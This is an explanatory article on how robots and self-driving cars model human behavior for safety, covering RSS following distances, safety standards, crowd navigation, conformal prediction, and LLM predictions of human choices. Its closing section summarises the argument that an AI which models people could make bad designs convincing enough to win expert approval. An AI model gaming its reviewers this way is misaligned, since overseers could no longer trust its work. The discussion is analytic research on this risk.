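Other drivers can also shorten the gap by cutting in. In the traffic recordings described earlier, the median driver who cut in front of a Waymo car left 7.58 meters. With the limits used here, that distance is safe for two cars at equal speed only up to about 13 miles per hour. Many of those drivers were going faster than the Waymo car, which shortens the distance needed. When the gap is too short, RSS requires the car behind to brake until the gap is safe again, so a car that follows the rule in dense traffic may keep dropping back as more drivers cut in.

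RSS considers each pair of cars separately and applies the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the calculation fast. This works partly because a car is not responsible for avoiding a driver who comes up too fast behind it. If it had to speed up for that driver, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Under this rule, the motorcyclists who ran into the back of braking Zoox vehicles would probably be responsible, but the rule would not have prevented the crashes.

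### Why not just count the miles?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose proof over testing because testing takes so long. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours of driving, and suggest that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take around 30 billion miles, or almost 300 years at the pace of Waymo's fleet in late 2025. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

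They don't think simulation solves this either. Suppose a simulator estimates one driving program's crash rate almost perfectly. A new program might, very rarely, make an odd move that confuses human drivers. If the old program never made that move, nobody would know whether the simulated drivers react to it realistically.

They chose the thousandfold target themselves, and showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes far fewer miles. The argument about software changes applies to either target. A proof about following distance still holds if the rest of the planner changes, as long as the car keeps that distance.

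### Who decides what people might plausibly do?

Factories have worked with fixed limits of this kind for years. ISO, the international standards body, published new editions of its industrial robot standards, ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, in 2025. They take in rules for robots that share space with people, which had previously been in a separate technical specification. One option is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before a person reaches it. The minimum separation is

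S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could move before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while stopping. C is how far part of a body can get past a sensor before it is detected, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the rule assumes the person is moving straight toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 meter per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 meters to stop. In that half second, the person could cover 0.8 meters and the robot 0.3 meters. Adding 0.3 meters for the rule's remaining terms gives a required separation of 1.4 meters. If the person were running at 4 meters per second, the required separation would be 2.6 meters.

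A factory can make its assumption more likely to hold by training workers, marking the floor and keeping visitors out, but a city has much less control over how people use its streets.

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for road vehicles. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about "reasonably foreseeable" behavior in a set of common driving situations. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how other road users move, including pedestrians and cyclists. RSS's limit on the front car's braking is an assumption of this type.

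The standard specifies which limits a model needs but not their values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and check them. According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Perception errors matter because a car has to recognize what something is before it can apply the right limits. For example, each time Uber's software reclassified Herzberg, her reachable set would have changed.

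Some binding rules give numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires a car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometers per hour (1.4 meters per second), which is slower than the walking speed a factory robot has to allow for. The regulation also sets a limit on how abrupt a cut-in the car must handle. If the car is closing on the other vehicle at 10 meters per second, it must avoid a collision when the gap is more than about 12 meters, or 1.2 seconds.

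The newest UN rules are broader. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

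Under the draft, an automated car has to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver." That standard alone doesn't specify how hard the car ahead might brake. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had worked out and applied the standard. According to a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could use different approaches. Some might compare the car with a model of a good driver, and others might set requirements for its behavior. Two approved cars could then be designed with different assumptions about the same pedestrian.

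The United States relies on voluntary guidance, which NHTSA is now updating. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the agency asked on July 31 for comments on possible topics.

### Why cautious robots freeze in crowds

In a crowd, reachable sets soon cover nearly all the available space. Suppose people stand at random in a hall, with one person per square meter on average, and each can walk at 1.6 meters per second. Someone could reach 87% of the floor within half a second, and 99.97% within one second. A robot that had to avoid all of those places could only stand still.

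In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem and showed that it also affects planners that use probabilities. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists.

Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty in the forecasts has little to do with the problem. It had seemed the obvious cause because, if each person's predicted position spreads out over time, these spreading regions merge and leave no gap. Many researchers had therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely or had capped the uncertainty.

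Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. If a robot knows every person's future path exactly, it can plan the best route through the space those paths leave free. Each additional person can only take space away, so in a room of fixed size the best route gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty spreads people's predicted positions over more of the room, which can only make the route worse. Even in a sparse crowd, a perfect forecast can leave no gap, as when a few people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder.

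People get through such crowds because they make room for one another. The paths in Trautman's argument are fixed, so they leave this out, and the "perfect" forecast is accurate only if people ignore the robot. A forecast that took the robot's plan into account could show the group parting as the robot approached.

Trautman considered predicting how people would respond to each path the robot might take, which is roughly how Sadigh and colleagues' car later planned its merges. He rejected this for crowds because it assumes that the robot can fully control everyone else, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His model instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them by a factor that makes close encounters unlikely:

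P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

The factor ψ is itself a product, with one term for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they like to keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if they would collide, 0.40 if they are h apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. In the most likely combination of paths, everyone usually gives way a little. The robot finds that combination and follows its own path in it.

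If someone doesn't make room, the evidence gradually outweighs the robot's assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them. A slow robot in a cafeteria can wait longer for that evidence than a car can.

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, using overhead cameras to track people. At nearly one person per square meter, the best version of his planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted people well but assumed they would not cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used method that mostly reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

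The planner that assumed worse behavior from people was more dangerous. It tended to choose long evasive routes, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

### Allowing gentle contact

A robot that helps someone put on a sleeve can't stay clear of everywhere the arm might go. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore count a plan as safe if it either avoids contact or keeps any contact gentle. They measure the possible force of an impact by

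Ω = (e + 1) × |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where v and m are the velocities and masses of the robot and the person, and e measures how much they bounce apart. Ω must stay below a set maximum. Because it depends on the difference between the two velocities, the robot may touch a moving arm as long as it moves along with it. In simulation and in a real dressing task, the robot worked much more efficiently under this definition than when it had to avoid all contact.

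The method learns how the person moves and keeps a margin around its predictions. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the person will stay safe for the whole task, whereas the drone's 1% limit applied to each moment separately. But the proof assumes that the person's next movement depends only on where the person and the robot are, and varies smoothly with both. That assumption fails if someone pulls an arm back once and leaves it there the next time, with both in the same positions.

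When the planner can't find a safe plan, the robot stops. Li and colleagues assume that a person beside a stopped robot will stay within the work area and never get hurt. That is reasonable for a robot arm at a bedside, but a car that stops on a freeway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

### Letting a simple check overrule the planner

A safety filter combines a predictive planner with a worst-case check. The planner uses its behavior model to propose the next action. The filter checks whether the machine could still stay safe after that action, whatever people did within the assumed limits. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged; otherwise the filter replaces it, usually with the nearest action that passes or with braking.

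RSS can serve as a filter because it doesn't depend on how a car selects its actions. Suppose a planner would follow 30 meters behind another car at 20 meters per second because its model assigns almost no probability to that car braking suddenly. With the limits used earlier, the filter would make the following car drop back to 43 meters. Waymo's onboard layer that checks each path occupies a similar position in the system.

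The filter can also stop a plan that relies on someone else giving way, such as the Google test car's move in front of a city bus. At 15 miles per hour, a bus whose driver needs a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 12 meters to stop. A filter that assumed this reaction time and braking rate would have kept the car in place until the bus had that much room to stop, whatever the model predicted.

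Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, name two techniques that can provide guarantees of this kind. One is to compute reachable sets. The other is a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

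rate of change of h ≥ −κh

The constant κ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. Suppose h is the distance between a robot and a person beyond a required minimum, κ is 2 per second, and the robot can change speed instantly. The person might walk toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, and the planner wants the robot to approach at 1 meter per second:

| Spare distance (h) | Fastest it may shrink | Robot's allowed approach speed | What the filter does |
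|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 4.4 m/s | Lets the plan through |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 0.4 m/s | Slows the robot to 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | −0.6 m/s | Makes the robot back away at 0.6 m/s |

The filter's worst-case assumption affects the robot only when it is close to people. Farther away, the robot moves as efficiently as its planner allows. But in a crowd it is always close to someone, so the filter would override the planner almost constantly and the robot would freeze or back away. If a wall or another person is behind it, it may have no permitted action left.

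Even with a filter, a planner that optimizes for speed will tend to choose actions just inside the filter's limits, so the machine may spend much of its time where a small error in those limits matters most. Tumova and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind often assume perfect models of the robot and its surroundings, which don't exist in practice.

Designers can relax the filter by using the forecast to narrow the range of behavior it guards against. If the person in the example is strolling and the filter assumes an approach of at most 0.5 meters per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 meters per second with 1 meter to spare, so the filter allows the original plan. The guarantee then fails whenever the person approaches faster than 0.5 meters per second, so its value depends on how often the forecast is wrong.

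## What can statistical calibration guarantee about predictions of people?

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to estimate how far off its next predictions are likely to be. It puts a margin around each new prediction, wide enough to contain what the person actually does a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators with developing the method over several decades.

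### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a behavior model predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers test it on recordings of 99 pedestrians that they kept out of its training data. They measure the error of each prediction, which is its distance from the pedestrian's actual position. For a failure rate of 5%, they take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors as the margin. If that error is 0.8 meters, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction.

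For n past errors and a failure rate of δ, the rule is:

margin = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The formula uses n + 1 because the new pedestrian's error is ranked together with the 99 recorded errors. If nothing sets the new pedestrian apart from the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore within the margin.

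If k is greater than n, no past error is large enough and the margin has to be infinite. A finite margin requires at least 1/δ − 1 past cases, which is 19 for a failure rate of 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million.

Most plans depend on predictions for several future steps. The chance that at least one of ten margins fails is at most the sum of their failure rates, so engineers who want an overall rate of at most 5% can allow 0.5% for each. They then need at least 199 past cases. With exactly 199, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded, so one unusual pedestrian could determine it.

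Splitting the failure rate this way usually makes the margins wider than necessary, because a person who is far from the forecast at one step is often far from it at the next. Engineers can instead record only the largest error on each walk. Nineteen walks are then enough for a 5% failure rate over the whole path, but every step gets the same margin, including the early ones that are easy to predict.

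### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. Successive forecasts of one person's walk are generally not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Engineers therefore usually count the whole walk as one case. Recordings from a quiet suburb are also not exchangeable with new cases from a city center.

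Conformal prediction needs no assumption about how people make decisions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as working "without any assumptions at all on the model". The behavior model could be a Boltzmann model, a neural network or a guess that everyone keeps walking straight, but a bad model leads to a wide margin around its predictions.

The 95% is an average over both new cases and the sets of past cases that engineers might have collected. A company typically collects one set and uses it for a long time, and that set may be unrepresentative by chance. True coverage typically varies around 95% by about 2 percentage points with 99 past errors, and by about 0.7 points with 1,000.

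### Using the margin in a plan

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) adds the margin to the distance a robot must keep from people. If the robot has to stay 0.5 meters away and the margin is 0.8 meters, it plans to stay 1.3 meters from the predicted position. If the prediction is off by at most 0.8 meters, the robot will be at least 0.5 meters from the person. The chance of keeping the required distance throughout the task is therefore at least as high as the chance that all the prediction errors stay within their margins.

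The researchers tested the margins on simulated groups of three pedestrians, using 2,000 past cases and an allowed failure rate of 5% over 20 time steps, or 2.5 seconds. The margins held for the whole period in 498 of 500 new cases (99.6%), well above the guaranteed 95%, partly because of how the researchers split the allowed failure rate.

The researchers then simulated a car driving through an intersection with four pedestrians. It kept its distance in 99 of 100 runs. The proof did not strictly cover this test, because they had too few recordings to set margins for the full 30 seconds and split the failure rate over only half of the time steps. They also allowed the planner to break the distance rule slightly when it could find no other plan.

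The proof assumes that the planner can always find a plan that respects the margins and that the car's movements do not affect what pedestrians do. Lindemann and colleagues argue that the second assumption is roughly true if the car drives conservatively.

### Failures can be concentrated in the dangerous cases

Predictions with 95% coverage on average can have lower coverage in some kinds of situations. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

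Suppose 98% of pedestrians at a crosswalk behave predictably and 2% suddenly step into the road. A safety margin that covers 97% of the predictable pedestrians and none of the others still covers 95% of all pedestrians. The car would meet a 95% coverage guarantee without protecting the pedestrians who step out suddenly, for whom the margin matters most.

Failures can also be concentrated in the cases where the car acts. If a car considers 1,000 gaps in traffic and pulls into 100 of them, a 5% failure rate allows 50 failures, and all 50 could be among the gaps it pulled into.

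Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they can identify in advance, such as children. But a person who is about to step out may look exactly like one who is going to wait.

No method can guarantee 95% coverage in every exact situation without further assumptions, unless its margins are infinitely wide on average. Situations vary continuously, so the same one almost never occurs twice. Using past cases to predict a new one therefore requires assuming that people behave similarly in similar situations.

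Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of covering at least 95% of every group that makes up a tenth or more of all cases. Covering 99.5% of cases overall achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would make up no more than 5% of it. They proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. Using this approach to protect every group as small as one case in 1,000 would require overall coverage of 99.995% and at least 19,999 past cases.

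### Margins can change what people do

A car that adds a margin to its plans drives differently, and people may respond by behaving differently too. If they do, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Researchers on performative prediction study the same feedback, but with a single forecast instead of a margin.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. When they calibrated the margin only once, coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%, because the reaction was systematic and pushed almost every path outside the margin. These failures were not necessarily dangerous, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

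Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that margins calibrated only once can be too narrow or too wide. In their simulations, each vehicle predicted and avoided the others. With three vehicles, the margins failed 40.4% of the time against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, the margins failed only 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%, but they were so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other and never reached their goals.

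### Correcting the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the margin as new data arrive. Their method keeps a working failure rate, α_t, and uses it to choose the margin. After each prediction, it updates the rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target failure rate, miss_t is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts. Suppose α is 5% and γ is 0.05. A miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, which widens the margin sharply. Each success raises the rate by 0.25 percentage points, so it takes 19 successes to cancel one miss.

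The actual miss rate approaches the target however people behave, because the working rate stays within bounds. If the working rate falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so predictions cannot miss and the working rate rises. If it goes above 100%, every prediction counts as a miss and the working rate falls. With these settings, the miss rate after T predictions is within 20/T of the target. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 2,000 predictions, or about 17 minutes at two predictions per second.

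In a test on stock prices, the adaptive method kept its coverage near 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed margin failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Unlike a trader, who can offset one bad day against many good ones, a pedestrian whose movements a car predicts wrongly is not protected by its accurate predictions of other people.

The margin widens only after a miss, so the method can't prevent the first one. It may even make that miss more likely. After 100 successes in a row, the working rate in this example would rise from 5% to 30%, and the margin would cover only 70% of past errors. The margin would then be at its narrowest if a pedestrian turned suddenly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over a stream of data a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

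Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used the method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* to help a simulated drone dodge a frisbee. Because the method can produce an infinite margin, which no planner can use, they capped the margin at the farthest the frisbee could stray in one time step. Like the drone that updated its confidence in a Boltzmann model, this drone became more cautious after bad forecasts, but it didn't need a model of how an agent chooses its actions.

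With a target failure rate of 5%, the drone's planner found usable plans in 80.9% of 1,000 throws, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. Its average minimum distance from the frisbee was 2.7, compared with 4.3 and 5.0 for two other methods, but those methods found usable plans more often, in 97.6% and 90.3% of throws. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planning failures to sudden jumps in the size of the margin, which happen when γ is too large. Their safety proof does not apply to the throws where planning failed. It also covers only errors one time step ahead, while a car pulling out across traffic needs a margin for several seconds.

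### Calibrating for people who react

One response to the feedback between margins and behavior is to recalibrate each time the machine's behavior changes. Binny and Dixit repeated the calibration four times, using a smaller set of new simulations each time. With three vehicles, this cut the failure rate from 40.4% to 11.0%, and retraining the predictor in each round cut it to 7.1%. Collisions fell from 2.3% of runs with a single calibration to 1.0% and then to zero. Without any margin, 35% of runs ended in a collision.

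The researchers' guarantee applies only once the margins and the vehicles' behavior have settled. When they ran more rounds without retraining, the margins began to change again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a guarantee for every round. They start with a very wide margin and reduce it gradually, allowing each time for how much people might react to the change. Suppose the current margin is 2 meters, new trials show that 0.8 meters would have been enough, and each meter taken off the margin can shift people's paths by at most 0.25 meters. The next margin can then be 1.04 meters, because the 0.96-meter reduction could shift people's paths by up to 0.24 meters, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04.

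In the pedestrian simulation, this method kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank. But it requires a known limit on how strongly people react, which is itself a modest model of human behavior. It also assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in what people do. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may break that assumption, because a slightly slower car could make her go instead of wait.

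*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recalibrating while the robot is moving. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the people around it would react, and measures its predictor's errors in that simulation. It uses those errors to set new margins around its predictions and plans again. In simulated crowds of ten, the margins held for a person's whole predicted path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calibrated without a robot present. The robot reached its goal without a collision about equally often with either method, in 98% and 99% of tests.

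The simulated people in these tests moved by the same rules as those in the robot's own simulator, so the tests can't show how well the method works when the simulator models people incorrectly. The formal guarantee is also weak in a crowd, because it adds up the failure rates for every person and time step. With ten people, five steps and a rate of 5%, the total is 250%, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about whether the robot will avoid all ten.

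### Limiting the size of the errors

Ordinary conformal prediction treats a person who is 5 centimeters outside the margin the same as one who is 2 meters outside it. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the distance by which people overshoot the margin. It picks the smallest margin λ for which

(total loss in the n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest loss possible in one case, and α is the highest average loss allowed. Suppose there are 99 past cases, an overshoot can be at most 2 meters, and the allowed average is 0.05 meters. The overshoots in the past cases must then total at most 3 meters, because (3 + 2) / 100 = 0.05.

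The method works only if a wider margin never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can otherwise fail by any amount. A wider margin can't increase the overshoot, but it could increase collisions. Extra caution can cause a collision, as when the robot in a dining hall hit a wall while trying to avoid people. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the control setting directly to the machine's policy and addresses cases where the expected loss may not fall steadily as the setting changes.

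*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines risk control with a control barrier function, which normally keeps the sum of κh and the rate of change of the safety measure h at or above zero. That rate depends on what the person does next, so the robot has to predict it. The method requires the predicted sum to be at least λ and uses risk control to choose λ from past prediction errors. A neural network then adjusts λ to the situation, so the robot is more cautious when people are harder to predict.

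They tested the filter in simulation with one person approaching head-on, and in crowds whose movements came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians:

| Method | Collisions in crowds | Reached goal in crowds | Collisions with one person | Reached goal with one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, no margin | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Barrier function, fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
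| Barrier function, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |
| Planner that samples many possible plans | 34.4% | 77.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

The adaptive margin gave the best balance of safety and progress. In crowds, the robot with the fixed margin was so cautious that it seldom reached its goal, yet it collided more than three times as often as the robot with the adaptive margin. This may be because a robot surrounded by wide margins runs out of permitted moves while people keep walking toward it.

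The researchers aimed for a 99% probability of safety at each time step, not over the whole trip. The 1% limit that Fisac and colleagues set for their drone also applies to each time step. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that their robot fell slightly short of the target because the network's estimates of λ are imperfect. They also expect the filter to do worse if people behave differently from those in the data. People may well do so around a robot, because the recorded pedestrians had no robot to react to.

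## Does a more accurate model of people make an AI safer?

Warnings, worst-case limits and statistical margins compensate for a flawed behavior model, but improving the model is a more direct remedy. Language models can now predict people's choices in many psychology experiments better than specialized theories. But knowing what people will do also makes it easier to steer or mislead them, so better predictions don't reduce every danger.

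### A language model trained on ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices, adjusting only added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's.

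The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. It typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These are geometric averages, so confident mistakes lower them sharply. Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. One was a gambling task with three options, while the most similar experiments in its training had two. On that task, the figures were 66% for Centaur, 54% for Llama and 38% for the psychological model.

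Critics mostly dispute that Centaur explains how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts responses better than existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science (2025) reports criticism that it can recall far more digits than people can. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers research suggesting that Centaur had memorized patterns in its training data.

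A planner doesn't need to know how people think if its predictions of their behavior are right. But a model that makes correct predictions through a process unlike human thinking may fail when the situation changes. For example, a model with superhuman memory might lead a factory robot to wrongly expect a worker to remember a warning from an hour ago.

The same research group later tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection, with 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur still predicted people better than the model it was built on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This improvement is modest but hard to explain by memorization alone.

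Predicting a particular person is harder. Binz and colleagues found that giving language models details such as a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference to the models' predictions. Past behavior is more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on data from 591 people who each did several tasks, so that it could use someone's choices in one task to predict their choices in another. The model predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur did.

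None of this shows that such a model could keep a car from hitting a pedestrian. The experiments consist of choices that researchers can describe in text, and the scores average over all of them. A model can improve its average score a lot and still underestimate the chance that someone steps into the road.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Most AI products use general-purpose assistants instead of models like Centaur. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several such assistants predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. It compared their predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems.

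When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gambles people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices, so they were informative but much too rational. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people chose.

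Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to overestimate how rational others are. Human reviewers may therefore approve a model's wrong predictions because they would have made the same ones. Google's test driver, for instance, expected the bus to yield, as the car had predicted.

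Newer reasoning models are highly rational in their own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, correlated with the higher-paying option at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. The gap was probably so large because the problems led people away from the higher-paying option. Bini and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern across a wider range of experiments. More advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, but often rational answers where people hold biased beliefs.

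A model can also reproduce a human bias without responding to other changes as people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on choices between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat or an upgrade made all of them choose the premium product more often, as it does with people. In people, such descriptions should also make price matter less and quality matter more. Among the ten models where the researchers could measure these shifts, both occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. A model that lacks them might predict that describing a premium product as a treat increases its sales, but misjudge how a higher price would affect those sales.

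These newer studies tested what models choose themselves, which may differ from what they predict people will choose. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study tested prediction more directly by measuring the probability that models gave to real people's responses. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant almost always made these predictions worse. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the average decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the raw models were improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite the shortcuts and biases that raw models pick up from human text.

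Newer assistants therefore probably still overestimate how rational people are, though these results don't show how large the error is in the strongest models. A more capable assistant won't necessarily predict people better, because developers train it to give the right answer, while people often make mistakes.

### Simulated users are too easy to work with

Developers now often test AI agents on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a customer or patient. These simulated users serve the same purpose as the human proxies in Overcooked, and some developers also train agents with them.

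Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Each simulator did the same 165 airline and retail tasks as the people, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one.

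The simulators made the agent's work easier in several ways. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", but a simulator often gave a full name, email address, order number and date. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also rarely showed real frustration when something went wrong.

They also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length. Its overall ratings were 18% too high, although it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

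Better simulators are not easy to make. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably score higher. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real users behave, it behaved more like them in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with a simulated user underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The study used 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded with the simulated user. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the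 simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Averaged over all six levels, the two success rates differed by only about 5 percentage points, because the errors partly canceled out.

Chance explains some of this, since the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time. But chance doesn't explain why the simulator predicted success less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates typically differed by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

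An agent trained on such users may never learn to handle missing information. Suppose simulated customers leave out the order number in 1% of conversations and real customers do so in 30%. If the agent guesses each missing number and is wrong half the time, it will act on the wrong order in 0.5% of simulated conversations and 15% of real ones. Training would give it little reason to ask, and a test with the same simulator would hardly reveal the problem. The agent might also miss signs that a person has become confused or given up. These failures could all occur even if the agent's goal were right, and a more accurate simulated user would help prevent them.

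Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Their own participants were only playing the role of customers, so real customers with money at stake may be even harder to simulate.

### The case for AI that does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. Their term "human models" covers models of what people want and approve of, as well as what they do.

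Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to test when the AI models people. For example, experts might inspect an AI's design for a city transit system before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what persuades experts, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to their judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high score no longer shows much knowledge.

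Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. If the AI learns to make bad designs look so convincing that the experts, though no less skilled, approve 80% of them, their approval becomes much weaker evidence, because an approved design is then good only 53% of the time.

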